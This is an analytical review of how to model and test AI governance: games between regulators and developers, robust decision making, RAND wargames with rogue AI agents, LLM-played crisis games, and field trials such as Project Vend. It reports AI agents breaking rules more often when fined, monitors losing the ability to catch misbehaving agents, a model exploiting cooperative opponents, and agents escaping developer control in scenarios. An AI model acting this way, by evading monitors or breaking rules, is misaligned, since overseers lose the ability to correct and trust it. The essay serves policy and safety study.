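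The maturity scores have a similar problem. To reach the second level, an organisation must pass seven thresholds at once, for things such as logging and how quickly it withdraws credentials. The registry and the generic framework lack controls that some of the thresholds require, so neither could have passed in any run. Unsurprisingly, the scores show that the thresholds fit the framework designed by the same people.

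All 105 statistical comparisons had p-values below 0.001. A p-value measures how easily chance could produce a difference, and with 1,000 runs per condition, even small differences can have low p-values. Prakash and colleagues sensibly give more weight to the size of the differences, but both the sizes and the p-values depend on the assumed detection rates.

Their sensitivity analysis does not settle the matter, because they did not vary the detection rates, which most affect the comparison between conditions. They multiplied the event rates by 0.5 and 1.5, doubled and halved the fleet's growth, and found that the framework still reduced incidents by 56 to 63 per cent. But raising the event rates adds incidents with and without the framework, so the percentage reduction changes little.

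The analysis of slow adoption is more informative, although one figure seems wrong. Prakash and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of the benefit disappears if adoption stalls halfway. Full adoption reduces incidents by about 60 per cent, to 0.111 per agent per month, so the rate without governance must be about 0.28. If adoption stalls, the rate is 0.186, which is still a third lower than without governance, so stalling loses about 45 per cent of the benefit. Very fast adoption only lowers the rate from 0.111 to 0.106. If the assumed adoption curves are roughly right, completing adoption matters more for a hospital than starting quickly.

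A real hospital could check some of the assumptions fairly easily. The seven monthly probabilities add up to 0.32 events per agent, so a fleet that starts with ten agents and gains two a month should have about 30 events in half a year. That is enough to tell whether the total is badly wrong, but not to estimate each probability separately.

The model would still lack people who make choices, such as a doctor who shares a password to get around a slow control, a vendor who hides a fault or a manager who cuts the monitoring budget after a quiet year. This is a serious omission for a method whose main attraction is that it can represent people and organisations.

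### Games between users, developers and regulators

Evolutionary game theory represents incentives and little else. Each population has a few possible strategies, and those with higher payoffs spread because others copy them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users either adopt an AI system or do not, developers either comply with safety rules or cut corners, and regulators either enforce the rules or avoid the expense of doing so.

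Let $x$ be the share of users who adopt, $y$ the share of developers who comply, $c_R$ the cost of enforcement and $v$ the extra cost of punishing an offender. The regulator's gain from enforcing, compared with doing nothing, is

$$-c_R - x(1-y)v$$

This expression is always negative, so regulators in the model eventually stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it benefits them somewhat, and avoid it if it harms them. The expression does not include the developers' fine, so no fine, however large, can keep regulators enforcing and developers complying.

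This result depends on the assumption that regulators receive funding whenever users adopt the AI system, whether or not anyone enforces the rules. Regulators therefore bear the expense of enforcement and gain nothing from it. The assumption may fit a private auditor whose clients pay the same fee for a careless audit as for a thorough one, but it is a poor fit for a public agency whose head could lose the job after a scandal.

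Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward $r$ for each offender that a regulator catches. When users always adopt, the gain from enforcing becomes $-c_R + (1-y)(r-v)$, which is positive if there are enough offenders. But successful enforcement makes offenders scarce, so regulators earn little reward and enforce less. Developers then cut corners again, and the cycle repeats.

The equations also give the averages over a full cycle. If $c_P$ is the developer's cost of complying and $u$ is the fine, then

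$$\text{average compliance} = 1 - \frac{c_R}{r-v} \qquad\qquad \text{average enforcement} = \frac{c_P}{u}$$

In one of Alalawi and colleagues' examples, two-thirds of developers comply and one-third of regulators enforce on average. Doubling the fine would leave average compliance unchanged and halve average enforcement, because less enforcement would be enough to deter developers. To increase compliance in this model, a government would have to lower the cost of enforcement or increase the reward for it.

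Alalawi and colleagues' other remedy is to let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only when the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce them then loses its funding. When everyone adopts and complies, the gain from enforcing is the funding minus the cost of enforcement. They set funding at 4 and tried costs of 0.5 and 5, which give a gain of 3.5 and a loss of 1. Their conclusion that careful users can sustain good regulation if it is cheap enough largely follows from this subtraction. It also depends on users being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one, which is hard when regulators themselves struggle to assess AI systems.

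Later games change the players' choices. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal repeatedly with the same developer and have five strategies, which differ in when users adopt a system and how often they check its output. Regulators are only a background condition. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies a three-party game to firms whose AI produces true or false information. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators, so any departure from the theory may reflect the language models more than real institutions.

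*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists open questions, including how public scandals change developers' incentives. A more basic gap for long-term governance is that time in these equations has no unit, so a cycle between strict and lax enforcement could last six months or 20 years. A modeller would need data on how quickly firms and regulators copy one another before using such a game to decide, for example, how often to review a law.

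### Fines may not deter AI agents

Most models of firms and regulators assume that a larger expected penalty means fewer violations. That is reasonable for a company that has to pay the penalty, but may be wrong for its AI agents. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports that adding a small fine to a strict instruction made agents less likely to comply. Perhaps the fine made the prohibition look like a price. Similarly, when Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, more parents were late.

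A modeller who used one deterrence formula for both companies and agents could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Modelling the two separately would be safer. The company can weigh costs and penalties when it decides how to instruct and supervise its agents. The agents' violation rates should come from experiments that test the actual AI models under each version of the rule, including one that does not mention fines.

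Those experiments should also vary how an agent's peers behave, because *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found that peer behaviour drastically changed compliance regardless of the formal incentives. A researcher could measure an agent's violations when none, a quarter, half and all of its peers break the rule, and use the fleet model to estimate the values in between.

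## Comparing strategies across many possible futures

A company can measure how its present agents react when their peers break rules, but not how the agents it has in ten years will react. A modeller simulating those ten years has to guess this, along with how fast fleets will grow and how well inspectors will keep up. Some researchers think that over decades, no single model or set of guesses is trustworthy enough to determine which strategy to use. They would use models to find the conditions under which a strategy fails, and then choose one that performs tolerably well in almost all of the simulated futures.

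The Colorado River is a good example of what they fear. In 1922, seven American states agreed to share 15 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the states relied on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921. In most years since 2000, people have used more water than flowed in. The states had 16 years of data, far more than anyone has on fleets of AI agents.

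*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. All three problems arise in AI governance, where experts disagree about whether fines deter AI agents, how likely rapid progress is, and how much innovation is worth giving up for a safer industry.

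The approach grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

Steven Bankes distinguished two uses of models. Consolidative modelling combines established knowledge in one model that can substitute for the real system. Exploratory modelling runs many plausible models to see how the conclusions change with the assumptions. In an early RAND study of carbon taxes, 1,611 versions of a model all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. Their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so the researchers could not use the fit to past data to decide which version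 to believe. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) applies Bankes's distinction to policy simulations built on language models.

### Regret

To compare strategies across futures, analysts often use regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would have done there. If $Y(A, f)$ is the score of strategy $A$ in future $f$, its regret is

$$R(A, f) = \max_{B} Y(B, f) - Y(A, f)$$

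where $B$ ranges over all the strategies under comparison, including $A$.

Suppose a government can require strict licences for AI agents, apply light rules, or start with light rules and bring in licensing after a set number of serious incidents. The table gives invented scores for each option in three futures, with regret in brackets.

| Strategy | AI stays safe | Serious incidents early | Serious incidents late | Largest regret |
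|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing | 60 (30) | 70 (0) | 50 (0) | 30 |
| Light rules | 90 (0) | 20 (50) | 10 (40) | 50 |
| Light rules with a trigger | 80 (10) | 65 (5) | 45 (5) | 10 |

The strategy with a trigger is not the best in any future, but it is never more than 10 points behind the best strategy, so it has the smallest maximum regret. An official who cared only about the worst possible score would choose strict licensing, which never scores below 50.

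With the same scores, the best strategy depends on the probability $p$ that AI stays safe. If the other two futures are equally likely, the expected scores are 60 for strict licensing, $15 + 75p$ for light rules and $55 + 25p$ for the trigger. The trigger is best when $p$ is between 20 and 80 per cent, strict licensing is best below that range, and light rules are best above it. Two officials who estimate $p$ at 30 and 70 per cent can therefore agree on the trigger even though they disagree about the risk.

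When strategies are compared by their largest regret, though, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which one wins. Suppose the list also includes a complete ban that scores 100 if serious incidents come early and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 90, so nobody would choose it, but it raises the trigger's largest regret to 35. Strict licensing stays at 30 and now wins. A fixed standard, such as at least 45 points in every future, avoids this problem, though here both strategies would pass. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the related rule of choosing a strategy that is good enough across many futures, and use arguments from decision theory and voting theory to select among versions of it.

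### Robust decision making, step by step

RAND's method, robust decision making, uses such comparisons in a cycle.

1. **List the parts.** Analysts and the people affected write down the uncertainties, the strategies, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. People who want different things can each have their own measure.
2. **Run the combinations.** The computer tests every strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures. Trying every combination of values is impossible, since 35 uncertainties with only two values each make 34 billion. Analysts therefore often use a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (2026) covers 35 parameters and two starting conditions in this way with 5,000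 runs.
3. **Find the conditions of failure.** A search algorithm looks for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes. One common algorithm repeatedly trims thin slices off the ranges until mostly failures remain. The result might be that yearly inspection fails when the fleet more than doubles each year and hiring takes over nine months.
4. **Revise the strategy.** People use this description to design something better, such as hiring earlier.
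5. **Repeat.** The computer then looks for futures in which the new strategy fails. The cycle ends when the remaining failures seem acceptable, or when time or ideas run out.

The Exploratory Modeling and Analysis (EMA) Workbench, an open-source package, draws the sample, runs the model on one or more processors, stores the results and searches them for the conditions that lead to failure. The analyst still has to supply a model that needs little computation per run, because testing 16 strategies in 2,000 futures takes 32,000 runs. Simulating that many towns at the rate of the second Emergence World experiment would use about 200 trillion tokens, so an agent-based model with simple rules is much more practical.

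### RAND's study of the twenty-first century

Lempert, Popper and Bankes used the method to ask what governments should do now so that economies can grow through the century without ruining the environment. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which has 43 uncertain inputs and follows the economy, population and environment of a rich North and a poorer South. In the model, pollution above an unknown threshold damages the environment, and governments can speed up "decoupling", the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output.

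Four measures of success represented different values. They covered either the North alone or the whole world, and either included the environment or left it out. Scores are average yearly rates of improvement, discounted so that earlier years count more. For scale, the twentieth century would score 2.1 per cent on the worldwide measure that leaves out the environment.

The team began with 16 fixed strategies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each of two regions. The strategy that raised it by one point in both regions did well in three scenarios modelled on those of a well-known environmental group, but in the wider set of futures it failed badly wherever economic growth far outpaced decoupling. All 16 strategies failed on at least one measure in many futures, with mild strategies doing too little in dangerous futures and aggressive ones wasting money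 in safe ones.

The team then tried strategies with milestones. One required each region, from 2010, to cut pollution per unit of output at least as fast as its economy grew. This strategy looked robust until a computer search found a future in which making these cuts faster cost the South about ten times as much as past experience suggested. The South's economy collapsed because governments kept to the milestone anyway. In that future, the strategy scored −7 per cent and the best alternative scored 6 per cent, a regret of 13 points.

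The next version, Safety Valve, relaxed the milestone whenever meeting it would cost more than 1 per cent of output. Its regret exceeded 2 points in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of these, pollution caused waves of epidemics in the South, and Safety Valve scored −10 per cent. Even the best available strategy scored −2 per cent, so none of them handled that future well. Lempert and colleagues suggest that public health measures might have helped, but Wonderland could not represent them.

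They then asked how likely the 51 failures would have to be before governments should prefer the best alternative, a set of milestones with no cost limit. The answer was that each failing future would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. If $\varphi$ is that ratio, the total probability of the failing futures is

$$\frac{51\varphi}{2227 + 51\varphi}$$

which is about 2 per cent when $\varphi = 1$ and 19 per cent when $\varphi = 10$. Someone who puts the chance of such a future at 5 per cent should keep Safety Valve, and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should not. That is a much easier question than the probability distribution of 43 inputs, although the calculation treats all futures within each group as equally likely.

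Finally, a panel of RAND experts proposed surprises that might defeat the Safety Valve strategy: a technological leap, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in virtual worlds and care about nothing familiar to us. These surprises weakened it only slightly. Lempert and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration and make no policy recommendations, which is sensible given how little detail Wonderland contains.

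### Adaptive plans and signposts

Safety Valve beat the fixed strategies because it could respond to events. Robust strategies are often adaptive in this way. To write one, planners first look for the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. For each assumption that could prove wrong, they choose a signpost, a trend or event that would show that it has, and prepare a response. They can also act at once to make this less likely or limit the damage.

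Light rules for AI agents, for example, might depend on companies reporting serious incidents. The signpost could be journalists or insurers finding incidents that companies did not report, and the prepared response could be compulsory inspections. The government might protect whistleblowers now to make hiding incidents less likely, and train some inspectors in advance in case companies hide them anyway.

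*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes signposts for AI progress itself. If AI systems complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that progress will be slow. The second signpost is difficult to use because most of the evidence is inside the companies. If planners can't see a signpost until they already need to respond, they have no time to prepare, so the plan has to include some preparations made in advance.

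### What happened on the Colorado

In the early 2010s, analysts used robust decision making in a study of the Colorado River Basin that involved all seven basin states. They calculated the best set of measures for each of many futures. Measures that appeared in most of these sets were candidates for immediate action, and the rest could wait until it was clearer which future was unfolding.

The states still failed to agree on how to share the shortage. They missed a federal deadline in February 2026, and that summer the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held less water than at any time since May 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). In August the federal government imposed its own ten-year framework, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River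 Operations* (2026).

The framework looks much like an adaptive plan, though it is unclear how much the earlier study influenced it. It sets limits in advance, such as yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet, and the government will normally issue new operating rules within those limits every two years. For 2027 and 2028, Arizona, California and Nevada must reduce their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, to 6.25 million. National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that Nevada sued on 24 August, alleging among other things that the government had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

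Nobody knows how the basin would have fared without the study, so this is not a clean test of the method, but it does show a limit. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that such methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. They can help people who disagree about the future, but the states mainly disagreed about who should give up water. Under the federal plan, the three downstream states could lose up to 3 million acre-feet a year, while the four upstream states have a voluntary target of 200,000. AI developers might likewise agree that everyone should slow down after a certain warning sign and still refuse to go first.

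### Proposals for AI governance

Paz finds that none of the major AI governance frameworks includes systematic simulation of a rule's effects, and describes the result as an uncontrolled experiment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also starts from deep uncertainty. It recommends that regulators be able to act early and scale up, that rules respond quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds suit complex systems. These aims are reasonable, but they do not determine which of two strategies to choose.

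In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes robust decision making, arguing that policies built on a forecast tend to fail because the parties either cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or trust it too much. AI companies already use triggers. Anthropic, for example, tightens its safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability. But these triggers are internal to each company and address each type of hazard separately. They do not cover, for instance, a model that escapes its developer's control but cannot improve itself.

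Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. A company that failed to act on its own plan could forfeit a bond. Mengesha does not run simulations, but the registry would help modellers, who now have to invent these responses. Companies may resist, since a vague plan leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

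Nobody appears to have applied the full method to an AI governance strategy. The science-funding study samples a broad range of futures but does not use them to revise a strategy over several rounds. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer. It compares rules for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system, using the same simulated paths for each rule, and tests its preferred rule with AI that is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. That rule gives the AI less authority when the evidence about it gets worse. However, its method relies on updating probabilities within an agreed model, and people lack such a model under deep uncertainty. The paper also deals with decisions inside one organisation.

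A first attempt could use an existing model, He's simulated market. A researcher could draw a few thousand combinations of its parameters, run all five of its regulatory regimes with each one, calculate the regrets, and look for the conditions in which the best regime fails. The results would be about an invented market, but they would show which unknowns matter most to the choice of regime, and therefore which data to collect first.

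### The analyst still chooses the futures

Critics object that an analyst can get the desired answer by choosing which futures to include. The invented table shows how easy this is, even without falsifying any numbers. If the analyst leaves out the future in which AI stays safe, strict licensing has no regret and comes out best. It also comes out best if the analyst adds a future in which companies hide incidents, so that the trigger never fires. If strict licensing scores 60 in that future, light rules 10 and the trigger 15, the trigger's largest regret rises from 10 to 45, while that of strict licensing stays at 30.

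RAND's study involved such choices. Lempert and colleagues drew 5,000 combinations and discarded more than half because the model's population in 2050 fell outside a range they considered plausible. The filter was reasonable, but the figure of 51 failures applies only to the futures that passed it. In an online discussion of the essay *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author concedes that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary but says methods exist for selecting them more carefully.

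Computer searches reduce the problem. In the future where the milestone strategy failed, the South ended the century as far ahead of the North as the North is ahead of the South today. Lempert and colleagues doubt that a group of experts would have written such a scenario in 2003. But a search is limited to the ranges and equations people give it. If fines in a model of AI governance can only deter agents or have no effect, no number of runs will produce a future in which fines increase violations, as they did in one of the experiments on company rules.

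Forecasters make a more drastic choice, since they plan for only one future or one set of probabilities. But others can later check a forecast against events, as Poledna and colleagues did with theirs. A set of plausible futures is much harder to prove wrong, so it matters more who chooses them. Mengesha would have a panel with rotating members choose them. Letting a strategy's opponents add their own futures would also help, as would publishing the ones the analysts discarded.

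Analysts can also calculate how likely a disputed future would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the three original futures in the table are equally likely, so the trigger scores 63.3 on average and strict licensing scores 60. In the disputed future, where companies hide incidents, the trigger scores 45 points less than strict licensing. Strict licensing becomes the better choice once the probability of that future exceeds about 7 per cent, so a government considering the trigger would need good evidence that companies will report their incidents.

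## Exercises with human players

Before a government relies on companies to report their incidents, it could ask executives to play the companies in an exercise and see what they do. Unlike a simulated firm with a fixed set of strategies, an executive may think of hiding an incident, or of reporting it so vaguely that no inspector follows it up.

Exercises can also teach the players. Officials deciding whether to shut down a company's AI agents, for example, may discover that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to do it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with them all in advance. If they are right, the plans officials have ready when a crisis comes will matter a lot.

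### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND, where Smith and colleagues work, runs "Day After AGI" exercises about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task a human can. Each lasts two hours, and players need no preparation. In many, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

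The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss the options and recommend a response. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players decide again and reconsider their earlier choices. Notetakers record which questions divide the group and which capabilities and plans the players wish they had.

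According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of sessions.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through networks worldwide. In all four runs, players argued about who was responsible, because the possible culprits required incompatible responses. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Through discussion, they also found steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Robust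 decision making uses computers to search for options of this kind.

All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but then realised they did not know which machines to shut down or whether the government could do it. A modeller who had given the simulated government a "shut down" action would have missed this problem.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on disputed judgments about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or fundamentally changes them, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate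 on the people likely to misuse them. Players also had to judge when to escalate and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sensible choice, partly because these measures would help whatever the answers to those questions are, and would also help against natural outbreaks. RAND concluded that the government should also consider monitoring the spread of such weapons, strengthening its intelligence work and writing response plans.

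Players can also be more aggressive than a planner might expect. *Cyber Surprise*, another RAND scenario, begins when China develops an AI system that closes the security holes American spies have been using. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players in the scenario's six sessions wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before they lost it.

None of these exercises shows which policy works best. Smith and colleagues leave that question until they have enough runs of each scenario to analyze. The reports mostly list what players felt they lacked, and players in an imaginary crisis are likely to ask for a lot when they do not bear the consequences.

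### Intelligence Rising

Robot Insurgency covers about a week. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, covers years of AI development in two-year turns. Four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn, a team may take any two policy actions it can think of, and it divides its research effort among the technologies on a prepared chart. It can keep either decision secret. All the teams act at once, and the facilitator then works out the consequences, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology on the chart is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

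*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies nearly always raced one another when research was public. Chinese companies usually acted in unison with their government, while American companies more often acted secretly against their government's wishes. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, and a team could lose years of progress to it near the end of a game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND has since begun playing to study when rivals would launch such attacks.

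Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement in secret. Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Sometimes they took strong action on safety early in the game and then lost interest, which is a problem for any strategy that has to last ten years.

No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. Ignorance does not explain this well, because in at least 25 of the 43 games most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some groups did pause before reaching that level of AI, and their games often ended better.

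The games also provide some evidence against the main argument for human players, which is that they can do anything they think of. People on the government teams often struggled to invent effective regulations. An hour gives players little time to come up with ideas, so a governance exercise probably needs players who already know what regulators can do.

### How much the games can prove

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but four runs are very few. Even if RAND had chosen the groups at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of groups wanting a shutdown would run from 40 to 100 per cent. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

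RAND invited players for their experience and contacts rather than choosing them at random, which is reasonable for collecting ideas but not for estimating how officials in general would behave. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* lists law students among those who played the president's advisers.

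Intelligence Rising found most of its players by word of mouth, largely in Britain and among people already interested in AI risk. In one of its more surprising patterns, teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. Because the players were mostly Western, this may show only how they imagine Chinese leaders.

Facilitators have a strong influence on such games. Three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran all 43 games and wrote up the lessons with a fourth author. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The rules also influenced the stories. The designers set the game up for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly an assumption. Each team also had its own conditions for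 winning, which may have made a delay at the end seem like giving up the chance to win.

Compressing years into hours removes much of what makes long-term governance difficult. The average game lasted about four and a half hours, so players in a game covering a decade would have less than an hour for each two-year turn. Nobody gets bored with inspections, and no backlog builds up over several budgets. The people who signed an agreement are also still playing when it is tested, whereas a real agency would have replaced many of its staff by then.

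### Replacing the players with language models

Experts are expensive and hard to schedule, while language models can play the same crisis hundreds of times. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) adds that researchers can change one condition at a time and compare each player's public statements with its private reasoning. It recommends such games for exploring mechanisms and generating hypotheses, but not as a substitute for research with people.

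*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely models resemble experts by giving both the same game. The 214 national security experts formed 48 teams, which advised the president in a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia, and the team had to plan a response. The game had 21 possible actions in total.

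Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China sought to escalate, to make eight versions of the crisis. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulate ten teams of six people in every version, or 80 games per set-up. A single model wrote each team's entire discussion.

The experts' choices changed with China's behaviour but not with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, while GPT-3.5 also responded to training. The models matched the experts less well on individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that a statistical test found no clear difference, and with 48 human teams the test could easily have missed a small one. The two more capable models matched the experts on fewer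 actions, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute for an expert.

The simulated discussions were also far too harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious weakness, since one reason to invite several officials is that they disagree.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so second-round agreement was no better than the 17 to 33 per cent expected by chance. However, each role seems to have had only one group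 of students, so the study cannot show how often two human groups would have agreed.

The choice of model may also determine how a simulated leader behaves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which has models play opponents in nuclear crises, describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. In that study, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them. A researcher who cast one of these models as a president would therefore determine much of the outcome by choosing the model.

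### A three-turn AI race

A small open-source simulation of the AI race from 2026 has no human players. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek play the companies that built them, under simulated American and Chinese governments. Each turn is a year, in which a company can take up to two actions from a menu of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. Panels of language models check the moves and score the results.

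The designers ran it dozens of times, but each run lasted only three turns. When the program announced a breakthrough in making AI safe, the companies tended to become more open. When it announced that the United States was partly nationalising computing power, they tended to hoard resources. Runs in which the companies exchanged more messages also showed more cooperation. The designers make no claims about the long term and suggest runs of 10 to 50 turns.

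The simulation has other limitations that more turns would not fix. The simulated companies always tell the truth about their actions, whereas deception was common in Intelligence Rising, so cooperation may look easier than it is. The menu also contains no treaties. The companies' behavior also depended heavily on the scoring. They pursued more computing power and money when the designers gave these more weight, and showed more restraint when the panels' alignment scores counted for more.

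The simulation can, however, run repeated comparisons that a room of officials cannot. Its designers could run the same shock 200 times with compulsory incident reports and 200 times without, then repeat the comparison with lying allowed. Ministers will not play that many games, and their memory of earlier games could affect how they played later ones. Officials are more useful for finding out whether a strategy is workable, including whether they have the authority and information to carry it out and what they would do if they disliked it.

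RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games, recommends emergency spending that starts automatically when job losses to AI cross a threshold. Simulations and exercises with human players would both be useful for testing this proposal. Two hours of discussion cannot establish where the threshold should be, but researchers could try several in a simulation and count the false alarms. Real ministers might dispute the job-loss figures, whereas a simulated finance ministry would presumably pay out as soon as the figures crossed the threshold. An exercise could show how long such a dispute would delay the money.

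## The case for trials in real settings

Ministers in an exercise know that no money will leave the treasury, and a simulated purchasing agent pays fictitious invoices. A trial at a real company involves real money, and some suppliers would willingly accept being paid twice. The inspectors are people doing their own jobs, so there is no need to check how well a language model imitates them.

The best reason to run trials in real settings is probably that real adversaries are not limited to a fixed set of tactics. Real settings also produce mundane failures that few modellers would include, such as a hosting service that crashes when dozens of people create agents at once.

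### Limited releases, sandboxes and monitored trials

In a limited release, a developer gives a new system to a small group first. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, restricting it to trusted organisations because it could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a later model released in two forms. The public version, Fable 5.1, blocks certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users. Vetted users are the least likely to abuse the model, so a limited release is better at revealing accidents than misuse.

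In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a system under a regulator's supervision, on terms they agree in advance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for such sandboxes and protects companies from fines under the act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. This protection gives companies more reason to take part, but it also means that a sandbox can't be used to test whether fines deter them. The act separately allows trials of some high-risk systems in real-world conditions. These can last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more, so a trial of yearly inspections would include one inspection at most.

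A monitored field trial lets agents do real work while somebody checks their conduct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators sample records of what a developer's agents do inside the company and for its customers. In one method it describes, AI graders read large numbers of transcripts to estimate overall rates, and people check a smaller sample.

The results depend on how much the monitors catch. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. If monitors catch 80 per cent of violations one year and 50 per cent the next, flagged violations could fall from 20 to 15 while actual violations rise from 25 to 30. A company could guard against this by planting fake violations each month and counting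 how many the monitors find.

### A shop run by an AI agent

*Regulating AI Agents* recounts Project Vend, a field trial in which Anthropic asked Claude to run a vending machine in its office at a profit. Claude chose the stock, set prices and managed the inventory. It noticed that employees wanted speciality drinks and found suppliers. But it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and at one point offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop had lost money after a month.

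Anthropic repeated the trial some months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

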